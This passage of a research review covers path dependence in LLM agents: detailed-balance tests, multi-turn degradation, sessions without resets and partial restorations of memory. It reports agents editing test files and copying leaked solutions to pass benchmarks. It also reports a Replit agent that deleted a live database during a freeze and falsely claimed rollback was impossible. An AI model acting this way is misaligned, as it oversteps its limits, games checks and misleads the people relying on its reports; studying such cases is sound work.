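The second experiment used an agent that searches for a formula to fit a set of measurements. At each step, the agent gives a language model an existing formula, a description of the data and some feedback, and the model proposes new formulas. The agent used ten model configurations and varied its prompts. Song and colleagues recorded 50,228 transitions among 7,484 formulas and found 620 testable loops of three formulas. These loops again balanced to within error.

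They also estimated a potential V for every formula. Their method gives each transition from f to g a penalty of exp(−(V(f) − V(g))/2), which is small when the potential falls and grows quickly when it rises. It then adjusts the potentials to minimize the average penalty, which they call the action, a term from mechanics. If detailed balance holds, the method recovers the true potential.

The difference in potential between two formulas predicts how much more likely a step from one to the other is than the step back. In the data, a₁ − a₂/(x + a₃) has a potential of 0.88 and a₁x/(1 + a₂ log(x + 1)) has a potential of −0.57. The difference is 1.45, so the step from the first to the second should be e^1.45, or about 4.3, times as likely as the step back. Across 1,317 pairs, the correlation between the predicted and measured log ratios of these probabilities was 0.92.

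To find out what the potential reflects, Song and colleagues used a search program to look for an explicit rule that calculates it from a formula's features, such as complexity. They applied the best rule to the 9,769 transitions with a probability above 5%. About 70% went to a lower potential, 26% to a higher one and the rest to an equal one. A lower potential did not necessarily mean a better fit to the measurements, so the models' tendency towards lower potentials sometimes led the search away from its goal.

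The 70% figure is compatible with detailed balance because it counts kinds of step, not how often the system takes them. Likely steps mostly go downhill, but a settled system that satisfies detailed balance moves uphill and downhill between any two states equally often, because it starts from the lower state more often.

### How strong the evidence is

Fitting heights to data and then checking them against the same data will produce some correlation even if detailed balance does not hold. Song and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on two kinds of artificial data. The first kept each state's number of outgoing transitions but randomized their destinations. The second consisted of simulated transitions that obey detailed balance, with the same amount of sampling noise. They also ran three more tasks on the open-weight model Qwen2.5-72B, and two "random agents" in which a model's guess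 at the next integer seeds a new random string.

| Task | Pairs compared | Measured correlation | Random destinations | Detailed balance imposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formulas | 1,317 | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.97 |
| Words summing to 100, GPT-5 Nano | 329 | 0.77 | 0.15 | 0.90 |
| Five-letter words starting with S | 240 | 0.58 | 0.17 | 0.88 |
| Numbers whose digits sum to 15 | 15 | 0.79 | 0.34 | 1.00 |
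| Words with a sum divisible by 10 | 7 | 0.84 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| Random agent, GPT-5 Nano | 455 | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.86 |
| Random agent, Qwen2.5 | 172 | 0.43 | 0.15 | 0.95 |

The formula result is strong, and it held up when Song and colleagues kept only formulas with at least 50 outgoing transitions, where the correlation was 0.82. The other results are more mixed. Two of the extra tasks have only 15 and 7 pairs, and the third scores only moderately higher than the random agents, which are supposed to fail. Song and colleagues' phrase "macroscopic physical law" is too strong for these results. They say that the correlation is a matter of degree and that the shortfall from the last column reflects a real departure from detailed balance.

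The comparison also leaves out most of the word pairs the agents moved between. In the GPT-5 Nano data, the test covers 329 pairs and excludes 8,805 with transitions observed in only one direction. The model answered each word about 31 times on average, so a return step with a probability of 1% would usually not appear. The test could therefore miss a loop with strong circulation, the clearest kind of violation. Song and colleagues checked that the one-way pairs are roughly consistent with their potential, but most of these transitions occurred only once, so they provide little evidence either way.

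A model could also pass the test trivially by ignoring the word it was given and choosing each word g with a fixed probability q(g). The long-run share of each word would also be q, so both sides of the equation would equal q(f)q(g) and detailed balance would hold exactly. Song and colleagues conclude that models have implicitly learned a potential instead of a set of rules and strategies, but a bias towards certain words would produce the same pattern. Their random-destination control can't separate the two explanations, because it removes any such bias along with everything else.

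No other group seems to have published a repeat of the loop test. The nearest independent work is *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (Geng, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026), in which models repeatedly rephrased a sentence, seeing only the instruction and the latest version each time. When Qwen2.5-7B always chose its most likely output, it alternated between "We begin with a prologue" and "We start with a prologue". *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (2025) similarly found that paraphrases alternate between two clusters. This is consistent with detailed balance but isn't evidence for it, because a system that only alternates between two states must move in each direction equally often, so it always satisfies detailed balance.

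Geng and colleagues also give a reason to doubt that equilibrium describes an agent at work. When GPT-4o-mini chose its words with some randomness, about 70% of its chains were still producing new sentences in the last 50 of 500 steps. An agent like that might finish its task long before it reached equilibrium. Groups of agents may depart further from equilibrium. In *Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, De Nobili (2026) placed copies of a model on a grid, where each answered yes or no after seeing its four neighbours' answers. He reports signs of non-equilibrium behaviour in some models, though he did not test detailed balance directly.

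### What a step without memory can show about history

Song and colleagues define a state as everything the agent retains from one step to the next, which guarantees that each step depends only on the current state. In the word task, the model sees one word and nothing about how the agent reached it. The formula agent keeps a database of earlier formulas, but Song and colleagues set it to show the model one at a time, chosen almost uniformly at random. Their result therefore describes steps without memory, and it can't show that history has no effect on an agent with memory.

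The past can matter even without memory between steps, as in the Pólya urn. Qwen's sentence was still about a prologue after six rounds of rephrasing, because each version kept the subject of the one before.

The word task also partly shows how long a trace lasts. Song and colleagues started 100 chains of ten steps from different strings, including nonsense such as ZZXX. Gemini reached ATTITUDE in 99 of them and Claude in 89, usually within one or two steps. Once a chain reached ATTITUDE, its current word no longer indicated where it had started. GPT-5 Nano moved among more words, but it could get from any of 630 of its 645 words to any other. Within that group, it meets Page's conditions for the influence of history to fade.

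Suppose the agent kept a transcript of every word it had produced, and its state were the whole transcript. The transcript only grows, so an agent that has written WIZARDS and then BUZZY can't return to having written only WIZARDS. (Someone else could delete the last line, but that would be a reset from outside.) Every return probability is therefore zero, and detailed balance fails automatically, as it does for the urn. If researchers tracked only the latest word instead, the chance of each next word could vary with the rest of the transcript, and there would be no single P(g|f) to put into the equation. The same agent could pass or fail depending on how much of its memory the researchers count as part of its state.

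Sagawa (2026), in *Stochastic Thermodynamics for Autoregressive Generative Models*, proposes a measure of irreversibility that doesn't require memoryless steps, since a language model's choice of each token depends on all the text before it. The measure is the logarithm of the ratio between the probability the model gives a sequence and the probability it gives the same sequence in reverse. Reversing the order of tokens mostly detects bad grammar, since "book a is This" is improbable whatever it describes. Sagawa therefore also reversed the order of whole sentences. With GPT-2 and the larger Qwen3-4B, texts in which each sentence describes a consequence of the one before tended to score higher than texts whose sentence order doesn't matter.

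Taguchi (2026), in *Separating causal texts from non-causal texts is not evidence of entropy production*, reproduced these scores but disputes what they measure. Sagawa's sentence-level score compares two different texts. Taguchi instead compared two directions of processing the same text, using models that can fill in a passage from left to right or from right to left. The resulting score separated causal from non-causal texts only weakly, while Sagawa's score separated them clearly in two of the same models.

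The dispute has limited bearing on whether an agent's own past shapes its behaviour. Sagawa ultimately wants to detect irreversibility in the events that a text describes. A model may assign a higher probability to "the glass fell, then it broke" than to the reverse order because it has learned how glasses behave, and it can do so without being lastingly changed by processing the sentence.

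## Agents that work through many tasks without a reset

Most agents that people use keep a transcript. If someone gives a programming assistant a dozen jobs in one session, the record of each job is still in the context when the next one begins. Standard tests of agents rarely reproduce this, because they reset the agent before each task. In *No Reset*, Froger, Bettini and colleagues (2026) ran the same tasks with and without resets. Without resets, all three large models they compared changed how they worked. Only one became clearly less accurate, but all three became less consistent from run to run on most of the tasks.

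### How earlier events reach later ones

When an agent starts a new task without a reset, its context still holds the earlier request, the commands it ran, their results and its own replies. The scaffold appends the new request, and the model produces its next output from the whole text. The scaffold then appends that output, so the model receives it as input at every later step. A guess the model made at step 3 is still in the transcript at step 30, alongside the facts the user supplied.

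When the transcript nears the limit of the context window, the scaffold compacts it into a summary. In Froger and colleagues' programming tasks, the summary covered goals, progress and next steps, and the scaffold left the most recent turns unchanged. A summary might mention a script for fetching contacts but omit that it stops after 130 of them. The agent can't reconstruct the original from the summary, so the loss is irreversible for the agent, although an operator who kept a log can restore the full text.

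An agent's earlier work can also affect its later behaviour through files. An agent that has saved a script to disk can run it again even when its context no longer contains any mention of how it wrote the script.

### Early answers that persist

These routes already matter within a single conversation about a single task. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split 600 instructions that normally fit in one message into pieces, and had a simulated user reveal at most one piece per turn. One instruction asks how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. He loses 8 an hour to melting, so he gains 12 an hour and needs 5 hours. A model that responds before the user mentions the melting will answer 3 hours, and that answer then becomes part of its input.

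Laban and colleagues tested 15 models on six kinds of task, including programming, database queries and arithmetic, and simulated more than 200,000 conversations. On average, models scored 39% lower when the instructions were split across several messages than when they came in one. Rewording the instructions to split them explains little of this drop, because models given all the pieces as a list in one message kept 95% of their original score. Most of the drop came from models becoming less reliable. A model's score in its better runs (the 90th percentile) fell by 16%, while the gap between its better and worse runs on the same instruction more than doubled.

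In the programming and arithmetic tasks, conversations in which the model first proposed an answer in the opening fifth averaged 30.9 out of 100, compared with 64.4 when it waited until the last fifth. Laban and colleagues think early answers contain assumptions that the model later fails to drop. The scores are consistent with this, but the problems that prompt early answers may also be harder.

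A further experiment gives better evidence that the earlier conversation itself harms performance. The simulated user gave the task in pieces over several messages, then repeated all the pieces in one last message. GPT-4o scored 76.6 after that message, but 90.9 when it received the same list at the start of a fresh conversation. The last message contained everything the model needed, so the 14-point gap must come from the text before it.

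Newer models still show the effect. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, Laban's team repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward and found that the loss had shrunk from 39% to 33%, and that some models lost only 10 to 20% on Python programming. In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested five models with the same kind of split instructions. All five did worse, with losses ranging from 0.14 for GPT-5.6 Luna to 0.22 for the much smaller Qwen3-14B on a scale from 0 to 1.

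Li and colleagues also tested whether the model's own replies were responsible. They took completed conversations, replaced every reply except the last with the word "Acknowledged", left the user's messages unchanged, and had the model write its final answer again. The average score rose by only 0.027, but the effect varied widely by task. Scores rose by 0.22 on tasks that involved calling software functions and fell by 0.13 on programming, where earlier drafts are presumably useful. Among conversations with a right-or-wrong outcome, the edit turned 303 of 595 failures into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures.

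Some of those reversals would have happened without any edit, since a model can give different answers to the same input. Li and colleagues therefore reran 40 Qwen3-14B conversations without changing the history. Replacing the replies raised the score by 0.36 more than rerunning alone did. The figure is not typical, because these conversations had gone badly the first time, but the result shows that a model's earlier replies can cause it to fail later.

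Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, attribute the loss to a misunderstanding between user and model rather than a lack of ability. This is compatible with early replies shaping later ones, because an early reply can carry forward a misreading of what the user wants. Having a transcript does not make the loss unavoidable. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, trained small models to behave in a conversation as they did when given everything at once. The models then reached between 92% and 100% of their single-message performance.

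This kind of path dependence is easy to undo. Laban and colleagues advise users whose conversation has gone wrong to ask the model to consolidate everything they have told it, then start a new conversation with the result.

### Sessions of up to 40 tasks

Froger and colleagues extended the question from one task to many, using two existing sets of tasks without changing the tasks or the grading. GAIA2 tests personal assistants on a simulated smartphone with email, messages, a calendar and contacts. Its tasks came in 20 sequences of 4 to 20, some requiring the agent to find information and others to carry out actions. SWE-Bench Pro consists of real programming problems. The study used 420 of them, from 11 software projects, in sequences of up to 40.

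In the smartphone sessions, everything carried over between tasks, including the state of the apps, so an appointment deleted by mistake would stay deleted. The researchers ordered the tasks so that doing one correctly never made a later one impossible. In the programming sessions, the conversation and the agent's own folder carried over, but the researchers set the project's code to the proper starting version before each task. Any effect there must therefore come from the conversation or the folder, not from earlier damage to the code.

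The comparison is a large-scale wipe test, with a fresh session as the wiped copy. In each condition, the agents attempted every smartphone task five times and every programming task three times.

| Model and tasks | Average success, fresh (%) | Average success, no reset (%) | Solved in every run, fresh (%) | Solved in every run, no reset (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, phone search | 87.6 | 86.2 | 70.0 | 68.8 |
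| Opus 4.6, phone actions | 83.2 | 80.2 | 67.4 | 61.1 |
| Opus 4.6, programming | 51.0 | 50.2 | 44.0 | 40.0 |
| GPT-5.4, phone search | 90.2 | 92.1 | 76.2 | 81.2 |
| GPT-5.4, phone actions | 70.9 | 68.2 | 47.4 | 33.7 |
| GPT-5.4, programming | 53.8 | 53.6 | 44.5 | 36.9 |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro, phone search | 81.3 | 76.0 | 58.8 | 42.5 |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro, phone actions | 70.1 | 63.8 | 38.9 | 30.5 |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro, programming | 50.4 | 44.3 | 41.2 | 30.5 |

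DeepSeek's average fell by 5.9 points across the three settings, though the fall on phone actions is within the margin of error. The changes in the other two models' averages are all small enough to be due to chance.

Consistency fell in eight of the nine rows, and it can fall even when the average success rate doesn't change. For example, an agent that solves one task in all three runs and another in only one run has four successes out of six. An agent that solves each task in two runs has the same total, but it solves neither task every time. The share of tasks that each model solved at least once barely changed, so a session's history rarely made a task impossible, but it did make success depend more on how that particular session had gone.

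The size of this effect is less certain than its direction, because Froger and colleagues give no margins of error for the consistency figures. One of those figures also conflicts with the others. Without resets, GPT-5.4 solved 60.2% of the programming tasks at least once and 36.9% every time. Tasks it solved only some of the time succeeded in at most two of three runs, so the average could be no higher than 52.4%, but the reported average is 53.6%. Unless the figures cover different sets of runs, consistency on the programming tasks fell by at most about 4 points, not 7.6.

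All three models did less work per task when they had a history, writing 20 to 60% fewer tokens. On the smartphone tasks this began with the second task, when the context was still far from full. On the programming tasks the agents inspected about a quarter to a third fewer files and started editing sooner. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 remained as accurate, so they seem to have made efficient use of what they had already learned about the project. DeepSeek v4 Pro reduced its work the most and made broad, poorly targeted edits. It changed existing test files 542 times, compared with 56 times in fresh sessions.

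These effects were like a scar in that an agent's past changed how much effort it put into a new task, and not only its answers about what the transcript recorded. But unlike a scar, they could be removed by opening a new session, so they fit neither side of the contrast between a ledger and a scar.

In one smartphone session, an agent wrote a script that fetched contacts ten at a time and stopped at 130, then reused it in later tasks without checking whether there were more contacts. Across 1,574 task runs, agents succeeded 77.2% of the time when they relied on scripts with a fixed stopping point, and 86.7% when their scripts checked that they had everything. The comparison pools different models and tasks, so the stopping rule may not account for the whole difference.

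History can also make an agent better at something its developers don't want. In a pilot run that Froger and colleagues excluded from their results, a configuration error left the projects' later code changes accessible to the agents. Agents found them during the early tasks, copied the official solutions, and succeeded every time by the third task. Agents in fresh sessions never did this because each reset erased what they had found, so a test that resets after every task would have missed the problem.

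Froger and colleagues did not vary the order of the tasks, so their results show path dependence in the broad sense but not in Page's narrower sense.

### Keeping more of the transcript or less

Compaction does not seem to explain the losses in the programming sessions. Froger and colleagues repeated those sessions with a window of a million tokens instead of 200,000, which let the agents keep nearly all of their history. Accuracy got worse for every model, with losses of 4.3 points for GPT-5.4, 7.1 for Opus 4.6 and 15.1 for DeepSeek v4 Pro. However, shrinking the window to 32,000 tokens on the smartphone tasks, which forced frequent summaries, lowered accuracy even in fresh sessions.

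In the normal programming sessions, compaction, which replaces the agent's history with a summary, acted as a partial reset. It moved agents some of the way back towards how they behave in fresh sessions. In the two tasks before a compaction, DeepSeek v4 Pro wrote 29% as many tokens as it did on the same tasks in fresh sessions. In the two tasks after, it wrote 46% as many. The figure rose from 50% to 60% for Opus 4.6 and from 78% to 94% for GPT-5.4. The success rate did not detectably change.

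### Training an agent inside a long session

Since no window size removed the problem, Froger and colleagues tried changing the model. Developers usually apply reinforcement learning to isolated tasks, so the model is never trained with a long, messy history behind it. Froger and colleagues used sequential reinforcement learning instead.

1. The model, before any of this training, works through a series of smartphone tasks until its history exceeds about 100,000 tokens and, in some cases, has gone through one or two compactions. It succeeds at only about a quarter of these tasks, so the history is full of mistakes.
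2. The researchers save a snapshot of the agent and its simulated phone.
3. From that snapshot, the model attempts the next six tasks in a row without a reset. It does this eight times, starting from the same snapshot each time.
4. Each task earns a reward that depends partly on how the later ones go.
5. Training makes the outputs in a task more likely if its reward was above the average for that snapshot, and less likely if it was below.

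For every task except the last, the reward is

Rᵢ = 0.85 rᵢ + 0.15 × (average of r over the later tasks),

where rᵢ is the score on task i itself. An agent that completes the first task perfectly but scores an average of 0.4 on the other five gets 0.85 + 0.06, or 0.91, for the first task. If it leaves its files and apps in a state that lets it complete all five, it gets 1. The last task earns only its own score.

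Despite its title, *No Reset* depends on the researchers being able to restore a saved state, which they can do as often as they like. Within each attempt, the agent has to continue from the results of its earlier actions.

They trained one model, Muse Glimmer-30B, only on smartphone tasks and then tested it on programming, with different software around it. The other rows in the table below show versions trained on the same tasks without one or both of the new ingredients.

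| Training | Programming success, fresh (%) | Programming success, no reset (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8 | 25.6 | −20.2 |
| Isolated tasks | 46.3 | 24.4 | −21.9 |
| Six tasks in a row, no long history | 47.6 | 36.9 | −10.7 |
| Single tasks after a long history | 47.6 | 41.3 | −6.3 |
| Six tasks in a row after a long history | 48.0 | 42.0 | −6.0 |

Training on isolated tasks did not improve performance in long sessions. The full method recovered most of the loss, on a kind of work the model had not practised in this training. But practising single tasks after a long history did almost as well, so most of the accuracy gain comes from getting used to a long history rather than from working through a sequence of tasks. Training on sequences mainly shortened the model's output, by 21 to 41% compared with training on single tasks after a long history. It is uncertain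 whether rewarding an agent for later tasks helps, because the programming score without that part of the reward was 39.1% and the margins of error with and without it overlap.

The model also improved on MemoryArena, a test in which later sessions depend on earlier ones. Its success rate on the physics problems rose from 35% to 55%, whereas training on isolated tasks lowered it to 25%. Froger and colleagues did not run this test on the version trained on single tasks after a long history, so it is unclear which part of the training caused the gain. They also trained only one model of moderate size, and larger models, which lose less performance to begin with, may gain less.

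### What remains after the context is cleared

Clearing an agent's context does not undo what the agent did outside it. The contacts script stays on the disk, and sent messages stay in other people's inboxes. An agent can do permanent damage without being changed itself, for example by destroying the only copy of a file and then losing its context. Carrying notes between sessions, or having its weights change in use, may change an agent lastingly even if everything it did in the world can be repaired.

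A case from July 2025 shows how hard it can be to tell whether damage can be undone. Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software businesses, was building an application with an agent from the company Replit. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, during a freeze meant to prevent any changes. The agent told Lemkin that it had destroyed months of work. In posts reproduced by LatestLY, Lemkin wrote that the agent had said a rollback was impossible and all versions of the database were gone. He ran the rollback anyway, and it worked.

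The deletion was reversible all along. According to The Stack, Replit's own documentation described a way to return an application, including its database, to an earlier checkpoint. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, also said that the company had backups. When the agent said that a rollback was impossible, neither the deletion nor the empty database was evidence that nobody else could restore the data. Lemkin told Fortune that he would have challenged the agent's statement if he had known then what he knew now. Even after the problem was resolved, California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* still incorrectly reported that Lemkin had no way to roll back the changes.

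The agent's apology for "a catastrophic failure on my part" was text in a conversation, and according to the documentation, a rollback discards the conversation context along with the changes to the database. An agent restored this way has no record of the deletion and no more reason than before to avoid another one. The lasting changes were in Lemkin, who became warier of what such agents say, and in Replit's software. Masad announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones, which would make it harder for a later agent to repeat the mistake, whether or not it knew about the earlier one.

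## Restoring an agent's instructions but not its memory

Replit's rollback restored Lemkin's database and discarded the agent's conversation in one operation. Operators can also reverse only part of an agent, for example by restoring its earlier instructions but leaving its memory files alone. Tallam (2026) tried this on a small agent in *Layered Mutability*, and the agent kept about two-thirds of the behaviour that the restoration was meant to remove. The experiment shows that a partial reset can fail. But the agent's memories came from a user who was asking for the same behaviour, so the result doesn't show that the changed instructions had a lasting effect.

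### Five layers

Tallam sorts whatever shapes an agent's behaviour into five layers, none of which covers the outside world. Pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, gives it its basic abilities, and post-training sets its default manners and what it refuses to do. The third layer is a self-description, a file about the agent's character and priorities that the scaffold puts into the context every time and that some agents can edit. The last two are persistent memory and any weight changes that result from the agent's own use.

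Each layer gets a score from 0 to 1 for four properties.

| Layer | Speed of change | Influence on behaviour | Ease of reversal | Visibility | Governance load |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| Post-training | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| Self-description | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| Memory | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Weight changes in use | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.90 |

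The last column estimates how hard a layer is to oversee. Tallam calculates it as

g = μc(1 − r)/(o + 0.05),

where μ is speed of change, c is influence, r is ease of reversal and o is visibility. For memory this gives 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.65/0.60, or 0.61. The self-description changes fastest but has the lowest load, because anyone can read it, compare versions and put the old one back. People can read an agent's memories too, but they can't easily tell how strongly a given memory will affect a later decision.

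Tallam calls the scores illustrative, and they depend heavily on how someone runs the agent. For example, if keeping old versions of the memory store raises its ease of reversal from 0.35 to 0.95, its load falls from 0.61 to 0.05. The ease-of-reversal score of 0.10 for weight changes is too low for a developer who can restore the old weights exactly from a checkpoint, but it makes more sense for one who wants to undo a single change and keep the later ones.

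### An agent made decisive, then cautious again

Tallam's experiment used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini with two self-descriptions. The cautious one told the agent to ask clarifying questions, set out trade-offs and be open about what it didn't know. The decisive one told it to take the shortest path to a useful recommendation and to keep caveats to a minimum.

While the agent had the decisive description, Tallam sent it messages from a user who wanted fast answers. One asked it to remember that "speed and momentum matter more than completeness". The scaffold selected which of these exchanges to store. Tallam then restored the cautious description, kept the memories, and asked the agent for advice in five risky situations, such as whether to approve an odd payment request or install a security patch that might break a customer's system. The larger GPT-4.1 scored each answer from 1 to 7.

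| Condition | Decisive trait | Bias to action | Thoroughness | Awareness of uncertainty | Fit with current description |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious, no memory (control) | 2.0 | 3.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Decisive, no memory | 7.0 | 6.0 | 4.4 | 4.0 | 7.0 |
| Decisive, with memory | 7.0 | 6.4 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 7.0 |
| Cautious restored, memory kept | 5.4 | 5.2 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 3.6 |

Tallam summarises the result as a hysteresis ratio, which is the change that remains after the restoration divided by the change before it. For the decisive trait, this is

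(5.4 − 2.0)/(7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68.

A ratio of 0 would mean that restoring the description had fully restored the earlier behaviour, and a ratio of 1 would mean that it had made no difference. The same calculation gives 0.65 for bias to action and 0.94 for both thoroughness and awareness of uncertainty.

These figures are rough. Each score is an average over only five tasks, so a one-point change on a single task would move the average by 0.2 and the main ratio by 0.04. The decisive trait had already reached the top of the scale, which may have hidden a larger shift and inflated the ratio. Tallam also told the judge which description was active, which may have changed how it scored a blunt answer from an agent that was supposed to be cautious.

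The content of the memories matters more than any of this. After the restoration, the agent's context contained both a description calling for caution and notes from a user who wanted speed, so a fairly brisk answer is a reasonable compromise. To find out whether the decisive description had a lasting effect, Tallam would have needed another agent that received the same messages but had the cautious description throughout. If that agent also scored 5.4, the user's requests would explain the whole effect. If it scored close to 2.0, the decisive description must have had an additional effect through the memories written under it.

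Tallam instead explains the restored agent's poor fit with its own description using a distinction from Perrier and Bennett's *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents* (2026), which Tallam's reference list credits to "S. Schneider et al." The distinction is between an agent whose identity-defining parts all appear within some stretch of time and one whose parts are all present at a single step. In Tallam's view, the cautious description was back but no longer worked together with the agent's other parts. Yet the description was in the model's input whenever it wrote an answer. Perrier and Bennett call presence at a single step necessary but not sufficient for the parts to govern behaviour together, and a conflicting note in the same input is enough to explain why it was not sufficient here.

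### A second experiment with neutral memories

The second version of the paper, from May 2026, adds a pilot study with 240 responses from two small models, GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. This time the memories were 50 short technical questions and answers that didn't ask for a particular style. Tallam also replaced the judge with two measures of how far each answer was from the control's. The first counts the edits needed to turn one answer into the other. The second compares their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a separate model assigns to texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.

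Tallam had decided two days earlier to go ahead with a larger study only if the hysteresis ratio was clearly above 0.30 in both models, and it was, on both measures. But changing the description without adding memories moved the answers about as far from the control as the full sequence of edit, memory and restoration did. On the embedding measure, GPT-4o mini's answers were 0.153 from the control with only the description changed and 0.149 after restoration with memories. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the distances were 0.130 and 0.145. Tallam accepts that the pilot can't separate the effect of memory from a general sensitivity to what is in the context.

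Two answers can also be equally far from the control and nothing like each other, so the restored agent may have moved away from the control without staying close to the decisive style. A change in answer length could cause this. When GPT-4o mini had the decisive description, adding the memories cut its average answer from 508 characters to 318, and Tallam suspects that the model was copying the short style of the stored exchanges. The edit-count measure is especially sensitive to length, so Tallam gives it less weight.

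The planned larger study would collect 2,700 responses from three models in three subject areas, but Tallam seems not to have published any results from it. Tallam treats one new condition, which restores the cautious description and also clears the memory, as the most informative comparison. But this makes the model's input identical to the control's, so the effect has to disappear whatever caused it, and any remaining difference would be chance. Tallam acknowledges that one of the planned decision rules would therefore be met automatically, and has added another statistic to address this.

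Another new condition, which replaces the memories with irrelevant text of the same length, should be more useful. If the irrelevant text changes the answers as much as the memories do, then the content of the memories makes little difference. But none of the planned conditions appears to include an agent that builds up the same memories under the cautious description, so the study still might not show whether the temporary edit affected what the agent remembered.

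### Hysteresis or an incomplete reset

A piece of iron placed in a strong magnetic field stays partly magnetised after the field is switched off. The field lines up small regions inside the metal, and many of them stay aligned. This is the standard example of hysteresis, because the effect remains in the system itself, here the metal. Heating the iron enough removes the magnetisation, so a system can have hysteresis without being irreversible.

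Whether Tallam's agent resembles the iron depends on what counts as the system. If the system is the model, the memories are part of its input. Tallam restored only some of that input, so there was no reason to expect the old behaviour to return. If the system is the whole agent, its memories are inside it, like the regions in the iron, and the decisive description is an outside cause that Tallam removed. The failure to return to the old behaviour would then be hysteresis, provided the description had shaped the memories. In the first experiment, though, the user's requests were a second cause. Tallam left the record of them in place, and so removed only one of the two causes.

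Researchers can test whether a behaviour persists because of a lasting change inside the model or because of the text already in its context. *Leverage Is Not Reach* (2026) describes an experiment in which artificially driving a single neuron made a language model switch to another language. The model mostly carried on in that language after the driving stopped. The researchers then left the neuron alone and gave the model an opening in that language. It continued in the language on 11 of 12 prompts, compared with none when it had an ordinary opening. The text already in the context was therefore enough to explain the persistence.

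Designers can also build hysteresis into an agent. *Controlling Long-Horizon Behavior in Language Model Agents with Explicit State Dynamics* (2026) describes an agent with a numerical mood that the scaffold updates as a conversation worsens and then recovers. The researchers measured the area between the mood's path down and its path back up. It was necessarily zero for an agent with no stored mood, 4.36 when the mood carried over in a simple way, and 21.19 with the strongest inertia they tried. A nonzero area may show only that the mood lags behind the conversation, whereas Tallam's ratio is meant to capture what remains after a reversal.

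If Tallam's result is due to an incomplete reset, the operator can fix the problem by listing everything that reaches the model's input and restoring all of it. If the description also changed what the agent chose to remember, the operator has a harder job, because they cannot predict the agent's behaviour from its current instructions and the damage may be spread across notes that look harmless. A complete restoration works in either case as long as the weights have stayed fixed.

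Clearing all of an agent's memory is a crude fix because it removes useful memories too. *TEPA* (2026) tested agents on file-handling tasks whose hidden rules changed over time. When the rules reversed, agents that kept all their old memories succeeded 20.3% of the time, and agents with no memory succeeded 29.8% of the time. An agent that withdrew only the outdated memories succeeded 95.0% of the time.

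### Why delay makes a partial reversal less effective

Tallam argues that self-modification works like a ratchet. A new self-description affects what the agent notices, which affects what it stores, which can affect later training. Restoring the old description before these effects occur undoes almost everything, but restoring it afterwards undoes only the change to the description itself.

Suppose an agent has 100 notes when its description changes, and writes 10 more each day. Notes written under the new description make up 10 of 110 (9%) after one day and 300 of 400 (75%) after 30 days. Restoring the old description removes none of them, so it becomes less effective the longer it is delayed. Restoring the whole agent from a checkpoint works equally well on either date, but on the later one it also discards a month of notes, including the good ones.

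Neither of Tallam's experiments varied the delay before restoring the description, so the ratchet is still an untested argument. A simple test would be to restore the description after one, five and twenty exchanges. Tallam advises reviewing an agent as often as its deepest changing layer changes. If an agent writes memories every hour, a monthly check of its self-description is too infrequent.

There is better evidence that early errors spread through an agent's memory. In *When Self-Evolution Backfires*, Shang, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that writes short notes, called skills, after each round of work. Existing notes are in the model's context when it writes new ones, so faulty reasoning in a bad note can spread to new notes that never mention the bad one. Over five rounds of command-line tasks, the agent improved until the third round, then lost most of its gains. Removing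 the notes the researchers had identified as the cause recovered only 17% of the loss.

Shang and colleagues plausibly attribute the rest of the loss to later notes derived from the bad ones, but some of it could also come from bad notes they failed to identify, or from notes that are harmless separately and conflict when combined. The figure is also imprecise, because the study used only 50 tasks to build the notes and 25 for final testing. They call the contamination "structurally irreversible", but this is true only in the sense that deleting the original bad notes doesn't undo it. Anyone who had saved the whole collection after the third round could restore that version exactly.

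Errors can also build up when an agent keeps rewriting a single memory. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (Lam, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who likes mildly spicy food. After several rounds of summarising, the memory records that the user loves very spicy food, and the agent recommends ghost pepper wings. If each rewrite adds an error of at most ε, then T rewrites add at most Tε. Lam and colleagues propose correcting the memory against an unchangeable log of the original conversations every N rewrites, which limits the accumulated error to about Nε plus whatever the correction misses. With an ε of 0.001, the limit after 1,000 rewrites is 1 without correction, but about 0.05 with a correction every 50. They did not test this experimentally. The result also assumes that errors add up, so it may be too optimistic for an agent whose memory errors cause further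 errors.

An operator who wants to keep the good memories has to trace what came from the bad ones. *Memorization by Design in Foundation-Model Agents* (2026) points out that an agent may have copied a deleted record into summaries, embeddings or caches, and proposes measuring what still leaks from each. The repair method in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) follows a record of which memories led to which claims, plans and actions, then reruns only the affected steps. This works only if the scaffold has kept that record from the start, and a missing link can leave some contamination in place. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) therefore judges a rollback by whether it repairs every derived item the operator has found, a lower standard than repairing every one that exists.

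Restoring the agent can also cause problems outside it. An agent restored to a point before it sent a payment has no record of the payment and may try to send it again. Because a language model can word the request slightly differently the second time, the payment service may treat it as a new one and pay twice. *Always-On Agents* (2026) surveys 435 works on persistent agents, of which only 27 include any way to roll back.

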